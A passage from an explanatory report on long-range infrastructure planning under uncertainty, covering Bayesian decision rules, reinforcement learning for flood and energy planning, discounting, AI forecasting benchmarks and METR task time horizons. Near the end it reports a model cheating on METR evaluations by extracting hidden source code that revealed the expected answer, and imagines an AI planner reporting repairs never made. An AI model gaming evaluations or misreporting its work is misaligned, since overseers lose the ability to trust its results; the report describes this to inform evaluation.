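against 140 million for building now and 151 million for never building. The full rule covers every belief:

| Start of decade | Build if the chance of a shifted climate is above |
|---|---|
| Year 0 | 55% |
| Year 10 | 59% |
| Year 20 | 68% |
| Years 30 and 40 | Never |

The city needs stronger evidence later because it has fewer years left to use the plant. But the calculation exaggerates this effect because it ignores the water that a plant built in year 30 would still supply after year 50. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes similar "end effects" in energy planning, where models tend to select gas turbines near the end of the period because they are cheap to build, though expensive to run. Planners can reduce the distortion by extending the calculation past the year they care about or by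 crediting each investment with its remaining value.

*Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning* (Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek, 2019) combined Bayes' rule and the Bellman equation in this way for a proposed dam near Mombasa, Kenya. Climate models disagreed about whether the region would get wetter or drier. For each 20-year period up to 2100, the researchers listed the changes in temperature and rainfall that people might observe. They calculated how much each change would raise or lower their trust in 21 climate model runs, so the decision rule took account of what the city could expect to learn.

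### Planning far ahead and acting one step at a time

Real problems have too many possible beliefs for an exact calculation. Receding-horizon planning avoids most of this computation. The planner finds the best plan for the whole period using what they know today, carries out only the first step, observes the result and plans again.

In its simplest form, this method treats today's belief as if it would never change, so a planner who uses it responds to news when it comes but puts no value on news still to come. For the desalination plant, at a belief of 50%, the planner calculates a cost of 140 million for building now, 151 million for never building and more than that for building at a fixed later date. The planner therefore builds at once and gives up the 6 million that the full rule saves by waiting a decade. The city would build at any belief above 44%, rather than 55%.

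Most energy planners don't even go this far. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues reviewed 308 studies and found that 71% assumed perfect foresight, meaning that the model is given all future prices and policies from the start. These include studies with many scenarios, such as *Low-regret Pathways for the Energy Transition under Uncertainty*, which gives its Swiss model perfect foresight within each scenario. Such a model may delay solar power because panels will be cheaper later, even though they become cheaper partly because people buy them. Another 11% of the studies optimised one period at a time without any information about the next, which can lock a country into equipment that turns out to be a poor choice. Only five studies optimised over a limited period ahead and then moved that window forward.

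### Acting partly in order to learn

The city in the example learns equally fast whatever it does, because rain falls whether or not the city builds. In many other plans, the action affects what people learn. Boston's three-year trial of conservation, for example, saved water and provided evidence of how much more the region could save.

Dual control studies actions chosen both to control a system and to learn about it. Suppose the city could pay for research that showed at once which climate it had. It would then build only if the climate had shifted, and its average cost would fall from 134 million to 100 million, so the research would be worth up to 34 million. A planner using the simplest receding-horizon method would never buy the research, because the method assumes that beliefs won't change, and under that assumption research adds cost without supplying water. Solving the Bellman equation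 gives the correct choice because the equation includes how each action changes the probability of each observation.

Dual control requires heavy computation, so engineers approximate it. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019) splits the planning period into two parts, counting the value of learning in one and only using the knowledge in the other. Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020), in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, direct the learning at the unknowns that most affect performance, while keeping the system within its safety limits. Those limits matter a great deal to a city, which can't risk the failure of a sea wall to learn how strong it is. Experiments also cost money now, but a later government will use the knowledge.

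To weigh the value of learning, a planner needs an estimate of how much they will know later. Climate scientists have begun to produce such estimates for coasts. *Perspective on Regional Sea-level Change and Coastal Impacts* describes "learning scenarios", which set out what people in, say, 2050 will know about the rise in sea level from then to 2100.

### Reinforcement learning for coasts and energy

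Reinforcement learning replaces the exact calculation with trial and error in a simulator. The program makes a decision, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its estimate of how good that decision was. In a common version called Q-learning, the adjustment is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [ *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ].

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the immediate reward, and *s*′ is the situation that follows. The maximum is the value of the best next action *a*′. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed estimate, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap each update closes. After enough simulated decades, the estimates approximate a solution to the Bellman equation.

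*Reinforcement learning-based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to Manhattan's flood defences. Its simulated planners reconsider the defences every ten years until 2100, using the sea level observed so far and about 80,000 scenarios for its future, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI technique boosts climate change defenses*. A plan's score is the cost of the defences plus the flood damage, and lower is better, so a $30 million wall that allows $15 million of damage scores better than a $10 million wall that allows $50 million.

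One alternative was New York's present method, a fixed wall designed for a historic flood plus a projected rise in sea level. Another was a wall that planners raise over time according to projections. Reinforcement learning cut costs by 6 to 36% under moderate emissions and by 9 to 77% under high emissions. The low figures presumably come from the comparison with the best alternative and are the relevant ones for a city that already plans flexibly. Letting the program combine walls with flood-proofing and moving people away saved a further 5%, or 15% under high emissions.

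Researchers at Penn State and the University of Pittsburgh also studied New York, using a partially observable decision process that updates its estimates with tide gauge data. Penn State's *Coastal management model plays the long game against the rising tides* reports that the resulting strategy cost less than a conventional plan based on a single cost-benefit analysis. When the researchers counted the climate damage from making concrete, the best strategy involved earlier and more frequent action.

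Costa, Vandervoort and colleagues (2026) worked with the city of Copenhagen on floods from heavy rain in *Learning long term climate-resilient transport adaptation pathways*. In each simulated year from 2024 to 2100, their program chose whether to add a measure such as porous asphalt or a storage tank in each of 29 districts. It cut the total cost by 22% compared with doing nothing. The program was otherwise compared only with choosing measures at random, so the result doesn't show that it would do better than the city's engineers.

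Costa and colleagues also trained the program on one climate and ran it in another. In the harshest climate, the rule trained on that climate cost about 3% more than the rule trained on the middle one. This contradicts their conclusion that training on a harsh climate limits the losses if the climate does turn out harsh. The training probably stopped short of the best rule, because an exact solution for the harsh climate would do at least as well there as a rule made for another climate. Reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find the best rule, and in a harder problem people might not notice that it had failed to.

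The reward also shapes what the program learns. Cheraghi, Bratvold and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Investment Decision Making for Value Creation in Energy Transition*, trained a program to divide an invented energy company's budget between oil and gas, renewables and carbon storage each year from 2025 to 2050. After 30,000 simulated runs, it scored 11.26, compared with 9.91 for the best simple rule, investing only in renewables. The program put 20 to 30% of the early budgets into renewables. But the reward included a bonus for putting in more than 15% during the first five years, so this result isn't evidence that a real company would gain by investing early.

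### How the discount rate shapes the answer

All these methods discount future costs and benefits, multiplying those in year *t* by 1 ÷ (1 + *d*)^*t*, where *d* is the yearly discount rate. In the desalination example, changing only the discount rate changes the best decision. Costs are in millions and assume a starting belief of 50%.

| Discount rate | Weight of a benefit in year 50 | Build now | Wait, build only if the first decade is dry | Never build |
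|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | **140** | 164 | 207 |
| 3% | 23% | 140 | **134** | 151 |
| 5% | 9% | 140 | **115** | 118 |
| 7% | 3% | 140 | 101 | **98** |

The results of the Mombasa study also depend on the discount rate. The city could build a large dam or a smaller one that it could raise later. At a 3% discount rate, the rule chose the smaller dam in 90% of simulations, and in about 90% of those the city never needed to raise it. With no discounting, the rule chose the large dam in 80% of simulations, because it provided 50% more capacity than the small dam and cost only 30% more. When Fletcher and colleagues added a desalination plant to meet higher demand, the rule chose the flexible option in over 80% of simulations even without discounting, because building a large plant at once saves relatively little.

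Ruiz Manuel and colleagues note that energy studies commonly use discount rates between 2% and 10%, and that a higher rate often delays the move away from fossil fuels. Planners can calculate what follows from each rate, but to choose one they must decide how much the interests of people in 2076 should count today. This choice matters more as plans get longer. *The economically optimal mix and timing of coastal adaptation in Europe* minimises discounted costs up to 2150, and at a 3% rate, flood damage in that year would count for less than 3% of its full value.

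A program can also discount future profits more than its users realise. Cheraghi and colleagues discount profits at 5% a year before they enter the reward, and the learning algorithm then multiplies the reward by another 0.95 for each year ahead. During training, a profit therefore loses about 9.5% of its weight for each year of delay, and a profit in year 25 counts for about 8% of its undiscounted value.

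### When none of the listed models is true

A computer that uses Bayes' rule compares the models on its list only with each other. Suppose the coastal city's list contains only two rates of sea-level rise, 4 and 8 mm a year, but the sea is rising by 12. After 20 years, with a measured trend of 12, the computer would give 8 mm a probability above 99.99%, because the readings fit 4 mm far worse than 8, even though they fit 8 badly. More data would only make the computer more certain of this false answer. Statisticians call a list like this, which omits the true rate, misspecified.

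The problem affects every method described so far. Fletcher and colleagues assume scientists will never add new climate models to the set, and they admit a broader set in 40 years could change the results. *Sensor-Informed Probabilistic Bridge Reliability Analysis* gives an example from maintenance. If engineers assume a bridge wears at a steady rate when its cracks are growing faster and faster, the repair schedule may be poor however good the sensors are. An algorithm in 1976 based only on Perth's old climate would have treated the dry years as an ordinary drought, as the engineers did.

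Planners can partly remedy this by checking the leading model's predictions as well as its rank. If the sea were rising by 8 mm a year, the chance of measuring a trend of 12 mm a year or more after 20 years would be about 0.03%, so such a measurement should alert planners that a model predicting 8 mm is probably wrong. After ten years the chance would be 11%, which is too high to reject the model. Prediction checks are therefore subject to the same delays as other ways of detecting a wrong forecast.

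Another remedy is to reserve some probability for "none of these". Suppose the city gives this hypothesis 5%, splits the rest equally between 4 mm and 8 mm, and treats any trend from 0 to 20 mm as equally likely under "none of these". If the measured trend is 12 mm, the probability of "none of these" rises to about 8% after ten years and 85% after 20. If the measured trend after 20 years is 8 mm instead, it falls to 1.5%. The reserve does little harm if the list includes the true trend, and otherwise gives the city a clear but late warning.

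Researchers can also test a rule on futures it wasn't trained on. Feng and colleagues found that their strategy lost less than conventional ones when the sea-level projections were biased, because it kept responding to the observed sea level. However, the researchers had to think of the bias before they could test it.

None of these remedies can detect a change that has not begun. If the sea rises by 8 mm a year until 2060 and then speeds up as an ice sheet collapses, the 8 mm model will pass every check until 2060. Even when the probability of "none of these" reaches 85%, the computer cannot recommend a wall height, because that hypothesis includes no forecast of future sea level. It can use a cautious default that people chose beforehand, or ask engineers for new models.

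## How well AI systems forecast, and how far ahead they have been tested

When none of the models on a computer's list fits the evidence, someone has to suggest new ones and judge how likely they are. Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, can attempt both because they can give a probability for almost anything a person can describe. In 2026 the best forecasting systems built on them roughly matched the best human forecasters on questions that close within weeks or months. Nobody has tested them on forecasts ten years ahead.

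### Level with the best people over a few months

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test with 1,000 new questions every two weeks. All of them are about the future, so no system can have read the answers. Software generates the "dataset questions" from published figures such as share prices or the monthly number of protests in Niger (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). The "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Both kinds count equally towards the overall score.

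In mid-2024, 39 superforecasters answered a sample of 200 questions. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best language model, which was given market prices. Without those prices, the best model scored 0.136.

Two years later, the gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final probability. It was the first AI system named on the leaderboard to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

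Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, there would be a 41% chance of it scoring at least as far behind them as it did. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, that chance was 14 to 16%, so they may well be slightly worse than the superforecasters.

Metaculus runs tournaments in which its ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots (automated forecasters) answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question in each tournament. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

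| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Chance could easily explain the 0.26 points in the last row (*p* = 0.935). In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, and all 274 together scored −12.08. Averaging forecasts helped the people in Tetlock's long-range study, but it helps much less when most of the forecasters added are weak.

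Some observers claim more than these results show. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), de Neufville reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, including first. A year earlier he had thought they couldn't compete, though he now works with a company that makes them. The tournament results fit well with the claim that AI forecasters equal the best humans, but it is premature to say they beat them, because the professionals' team has finished ahead in all six comparisons, however narrowly.

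### The 2024 baseline and the market price

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*, which objects that the benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with forecasts people made in July 2024. The AI systems and the people answered different questions, so the institute has to estimate how hard each question was and adjust the scores. The institute says that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and that results may shift as more answers come in. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

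Halfway through the nine-day exercise, the organisers let the superforecasters see each other's forecasts and discuss the questions, so Good Judgment's further claim that they worked largely alone is overstated. But each question received only about eight forecasts, fewer than the 16 or more that Good Judgment normally uses.

New AI systems also enter ForecastBench every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human baseline by luck, as a superforecaster points out in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In March 2026, four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary ranking, and by mid-April only one did. The Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem of an old baseline because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. People and bots had close results there too, so the objection weakens the ForecastBench result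 more than the general conclusion.

A harder problem is that some systems copy the market prices they are given. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites the institute's own finding that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. On 26 of 122 questions, it gave exactly the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 entries on ForecastBench up to August and found that, after adjusting for the number of entries, none had beaten the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

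A system that matches the market is useful to someone who has no time to look up the price. But Boston's water demand in 2076 has no market price, and a planner can't assume that a system that forecasts well with market prices will do as well without them.

### How far ahead the questions look

Each dataset question in ForecastBench has eight forecast horizons, from 7 days to 10 years. The 2024 results covered only the four shortest, up to 180 days. The three-year forecasts from that first round come due in July 2027 and the ten-year forecasts in July 2034. The Cassi entry in the dispute over parity is dated 10 May 2026, so only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts could have come due by the end of July 2026.

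Metaculus questions also close quickly. The 297 questions in the spring 2026 tournament concerned events between January and May, according to Metaculus. One typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

None of this tests a forecast even five years ahead. ForecastBench will eventually have ten-year results, but the first will cover models from 2024, which newer ones have already replaced. The systems that matched superforecasters in 2026 will not have ten-year scores until 2036. Until then, their short-range accuracy is only indirect evidence of their long-range accuracy, because accuracy declines at different rates on different topics as forecasts reach further ahead, as it did in Tetlock's study.

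### More capable models, worse long forecasts

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that an AI model's advantage in short-range forecasts can become a disadvantage in longer-range ones. The researchers had AI players compete in Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires. They paused each game partway, described its state in words and asked language models what would happen later. The games were new, so their outcomes couldn't be in any model's training data.

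The models forecast each empire's treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies and overall score. For each quantity they gave five values, from one that the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below to one that it had a 90% chance of falling below. The researchers scored these ranges with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold *z*:

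CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*.

*F*(*z*) is the stated chance that the outcome will be no higher than *z*, and *y* is the actual outcome. The last term is 1 when *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

Merrill and colleagues then ranked 28 models by their general ability on standard tests and compared this ranking with the models' forecasting accuracy. A correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse. The correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 (95% range −0.72 to −0.02) at the longest.

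The reversal came from the top of the forecast range. On the four quantities that often fell, the correlation for the 90% value went from +0.78 to −0.57 as the horizon grew, while the correlation for the 10% value hardly changed. More capable models detected growth more precisely and projected it further ahead, so their high values were far above the outcome when a war or conquest ended the growth. The reversal did not occur for the number of technologies, which can't fall in the game.

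To isolate the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure reduced transmission. Models received 60 steps of the rise as bare numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. The correlation was −0.62. It was +0.61 when linear growth preceded the same kind of drop, so the drop alone doesn't produce the effect, and the growth before it must be accelerating.

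The table adds the results on real data, again with only the numbers given and the subject left unnamed. The last column shows how much the correlation changed when the instructions named the subject.

| Series | Furthest ahead | Correlation | Change when named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | 210 steps | −0.62 | +0.24 |
| Covid-19 cases, 60 countries | 210 days | −0.54 | +0.88 |
| House prices, 19 American cities | 36 months | −0.67 | +0.86 |
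| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | 48 months | −0.59 | 0.00 |
| Measles cases, American states | 20 weeks | −0.41 | +0.36 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation data because their growth trends had broken, so those results can't show how often models fail like this in practice. The measles data are a fairer sample because they include every usable season from 1928 to 1962, mild or severe. The correlation still fell from +0.64 at two weeks to about −0.4 at 16 and 20 weeks. The abler models' high values were closer to the real peak in severe seasons, but these models lost their advantage in ordinary ones. A health agency that mostly fears a severe outbreak might still prefer them. The correlation did not reverse for influenza, which grew less explosively.

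Naming the subject helped most with Covid-19, where the instructions gave the country and the starting date. Some of that improvement may come from memory, since the models could have read the actual case numbers. In the measles test, the instructions identified the numbers only as data on a communicable disease, which can't have revealed the outcome. That hint still moved the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08, so background knowledge probably helps.

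It did not help with hyperinflation, although the models identified the crisis 46 of the 48 times they were asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s. In its written reasoning, the model noted that a currency reform might end the inflation, but it still extended the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions can hide how far a forecast was from the outcome. Suppose a city has 1,000 cases of a disease a week, and two models forecast the weekly number 20 weeks later. Model A gives a 20% chance of 500 cases and an 80% chance of 5,000. Model B gives a 25% chance of 500 and a 75% chance of 500,000. The number turns out to be 500. B scores better on whether there would be more than 1,000 cases, with a Brier score of 0.56 against A's 0.64 (lower is better). But on the continuous ranked probability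 score (CRPS), which takes into account the size of the error, B's 280,969 is nearly 100 times worse than A's 2,880. A hospital that built wards for 500,000 cases a week would have wasted a great deal of money.

Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in the strategy games. On the four quantities that often fell, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.50 with CRPS, and +0.50 when they converted the same forecasts to yes-or-no answers. ForecastBench has so far used only yes-or-no questions, though the institute planned to add ranges in autumn 2026. Metaculus already asks for ranges, and on 21 numeric questions in spring 2026 the bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points. This sample is small and covers only a few months, but it shows that the fault doesn't affect every numerical forecast.

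The study lists 29 models from seven companies, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, with none released after spring 2026. The models had no web search and, in the tests on epidemics and real data, almost no time to reason. More reasoning might not help, because in the strategy games the reversal was stronger among the models that reasoned (−0.56). Nobody has reported the same test on a complete forecasting system like Cassi's.

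The fault may also persist in newer models. The researchers compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, before and after the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Larger size and extra training each made the long forecasts worse after a break. The extra training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

A planner can't fix this just by having a model forecast that growth will stop, the mistake energy modellers made about solar power. AI forecasters have also been too cautious about AI progress, like the human forecasters whose record Todd scored. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that AI solved one in September.

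### Forecasting what a decision would change

Planners need conditional forecasts, and early language models had trouble with questions about two events at once. In Karger and colleagues' benchmark, the best model had a Brier score of 0.130 on these questions and superforecasters had 0.076 (lower is better), even though the superforecasters' answers were calculated as if the two events were independent.

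Alexander spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, who had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions, apparently because the systems partly misread what a condition meant. The researchers expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters, but would not guess whether it was better than an average intelligent person. They expected results from a new benchmark within a few months. Several companies already offer conditional forecasts.

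An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead about cause and effect. Governments adopt mask rules when deaths are already rising, so a forecast can correctly link the rules with more deaths even if the rules don't cause them. To find out how an election result would affect the economy, Alexander suggests forecasting separately for each combination of other facts, such as whether the economy was already weak and whether the country was at war, then comparing cases that differ only in who won.

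Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to examine, but examining them takes little compute for an AI system. The list of facts has to include whatever influences both the decision and the result, and leave out anything the decision changes. If a dam lowers the price of water, comparing only cases with the same price would miss part of the dam's effect.

Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no study of it. The institute is using Freeciv to test how well it works. Unlike with a real city, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see the decision's true effect. The results will apply to the real world only if AI systems lose about as much accuracy on causal questions there as they do in the game, which is plausible but unproven.

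### Asking about a past the model has read about

We can't reliably use the historical record of the last fifty years to test a 2026 model by, for example, asking it to forecast 2016 from what people knew in 2006, because the model has read about 2016. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu point out that we can't distinguish forecasting ability from recall for any date before a model's training data end.

Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't reliably stop it from using what it knows about them, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), especially when that knowledge affects the answer only indirectly. For example, a question about an airline's profits in 2020 doesn't mention a pandemic, but a model trained on text about Covid-19 may still give a suspiciously low figure.

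Testers can use events that happened after a model's training data ends, but that gives them months of history rather than decades. A good forecasting system also has to search for news, and the web now shows how those events turned out. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives the example of Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor of New York. Any system that looks up his campaign today will find that he won. Restricting the search to older pages helps only partly, because people update old pages.

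Owain Evans, an AI researcher, has proposed training a model only on text up to 2019 and then asking it about events such as Covid-19. If the training text includes nothing written after the cutoff and the model can't search the current web, it has no access to the answers.

### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have built models of this kind, some with much earlier cutoff dates. The table draws on the survey in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a similar model for Polish, and on reports about talkie, a model with a 1930 cutoff.

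| Models | Training text ends | Longest forecast that someone could check in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TiMaGPT, 12 models | 2011 to 2022 | 15 years |
| ChronoGPT, one model a year | 1999 to 2024 | 27 years |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 113 years |
| talkie | 1930 | 96 years |
| TypewriterLM | Before 1913 | 113 years |

Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how hard the text was for the model to predict, in bits per byte. The difficulty rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

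This measure is very different from a scored forecast, because the figure rises with new words and names as well as with unexpected events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares text from before and after the date each model's training text ends. The later text was 41% more surprising to talkie and 30% more surprising to TypewriterLM. It was also 42% more surprising to a version of Llama 3.1 whose training text ends in 2023, though that later text could be at most about three years newer. The measure therefore gives little evidence of how quickly forecasts get worse as they look further ahead.

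When asked about 2026, talkie predicted a Europe of a billion people and steamships that would take ten days to cross from London to New York, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in under a week. Talkie also rated a second world war unlikely. These answers are anecdotal and can't be scored because they lack the necessary probabilities and dates.

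It is also difficult to keep later knowledge out of old text, because an old book can have a modern introduction or a wrong date in a library catalogue. Talkie can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so a correct forecast about the 1940s might come from leaked knowledge. Talkie is also much weaker than current systems. Given examples of computer programs, it could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. A system of 2026 might therefore forecast well even if Talkie forecasts badly.

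Levine and colleagues plan larger models and better tests of how forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. A fair test would also need questions written at the time, because people writing questions today about the years after 1999 will tend to ask about things that turned out to matter, such as the 2008 financial crisis. For example, researchers could use Tetlock's 1997 border questions to ask the 1999 ChronoGPT model which borders would change by 2024, then compare its Brier score with the 0.15 that people achieved at 25 years. Nobody seems to have published a test like this.

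## How AI agents perform on long tasks

A planner has to act on a forecast, watch what happens and act again. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have become much better at long ones. The best-known measure is the task time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025.

### Measuring agents in human hours

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. AI agents then try each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. For a task that takes a person *t* hours, METR fits a curve of the form

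chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the agent's task time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a task time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it didn't have an even chance at every task of that length. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Letting it try again would not have helped with many of its failures.

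In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The doubling time of AI agents' time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake had already lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

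The main difficulty is measuring performance on long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set took eight hours or more, even though METR had just doubled the number of tasks that long (METR, 2026). METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR often has to guess how long people would need for the longest tasks. In January she forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought that was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5 to 66. The 27 hours reported in November is close to her first forecast, though METR measured it on different tasks.

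Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't add the same difficulty each time, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Agents can also raise their scores by cheating. In June, METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. An AI planner judged by interim results could cheat too. For example, if a city rewarded it for the number of leaks it reported as repaired, it could report repairs that were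 never made.

### Ordinary work and matters of judgement

Agents do less well on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the company's own use of agents for research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents, working without human help, finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two October figures, reaches 50% at a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

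Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a wider gap at the stricter standard of 80% success. He converted models' scores on another index into METR-style horizons, which came out 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Staff sometimes give agents badly specified or impossible tasks, which METR excludes. This may explain part of the gap, but planning a city's water would also be a badly specified task.

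Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. A METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen.

Judgement has also improved more slowly than coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models in November to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, and models from a year earlier clearly below it. Choosing between a dam and a conservation programme is more like designing a test than fixing code, because no one can quickly check whether the choice was right.

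### From 27 hours to fifty years

Fifty years of work, the length of a career or a long plan, comes to 100,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. That is about 12 doublings from 27 hours. If METR's trend continued that far at its present pace, those doublings would take about three and a half years. The table shows how the date changes with the assumptions.

| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | 100,000 hours reached in |
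|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | Mid-2030 |
| 12 hours (METR's figure 2.3 times too long) | 3.6 months | Late 2030 |
| 2.2 hours (estimate from OpenAI's own work) | 3.6 months | Mid-2031 |
| 27 hours | 7 months | Late 2033 |

Because task horizons grow exponentially, a twelvefold error in the starting point delays the result by only about a year. The doubling time matters more. METR estimated a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to early 2025, and in 2025 AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* used that estimate to project horizons as long as a human lifetime around 2040. That projection required 80% success and started from much weaker models.

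AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also gives a reason to expect the trend to speed up. People complete long projects by dividing them into stages, learning what each stage needs and regrouping when something fails. Once an AI system has these skills, going from one-year tasks to thousand-year tasks may take less new ability than going from one-minute tasks to one-day tasks. The METR researcher sees some merit in this argument but notes that there is little evidence about the size of the effect. In AI Futures Project's model, changing only the assumption about this effect moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

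The first row of the table, even if it proves exactly right, would not show that an AI system in 2030 can keep a plan on course until 2080. The task time horizon measures working hours, and a long plan may need few of them. If reviewing a city's water plan takes 100 hours a year, fifty years of reviews take 5,000 hours, a time horizon the trend would reach in early 2029.

METR counts work as one long task only if its parts depend on each other, as when each repair to a complex program reveals a new fault. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The 5,000 hours of reviews of a water plan depend on each other, because a wrong assumption in year 5 may not show up until year 20. But an agent repairing a program can run it again straight away to see whether the repair worked, while an agent reviewing a water plan may have to wait years to discover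 a mistake.

Even a much more capable agent would face that delay. Agents usually finish METR's tasks several times faster than people do, but tide gauges add only one annual average each year. The engineer in the sea-level example needed 15 years of readings to have an 87% chance of picking the right rate. An agent that worked a thousand times as fast would still have to wait for those readings unless it found other evidence.

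METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear success criteria that a computer can check. Most projects that take people months involve working with others. The researcher points out that the earlier tasks involved no back-and-forth with a human, so it is unclear whether a three-year horizon would describe an agent that can replace an employee who has a manager to consult, or one that needs no manager. One AI Futures Project forecaster thought an agent might need a measured horizon of 1,200 years before it could handle a few months of real programming work.

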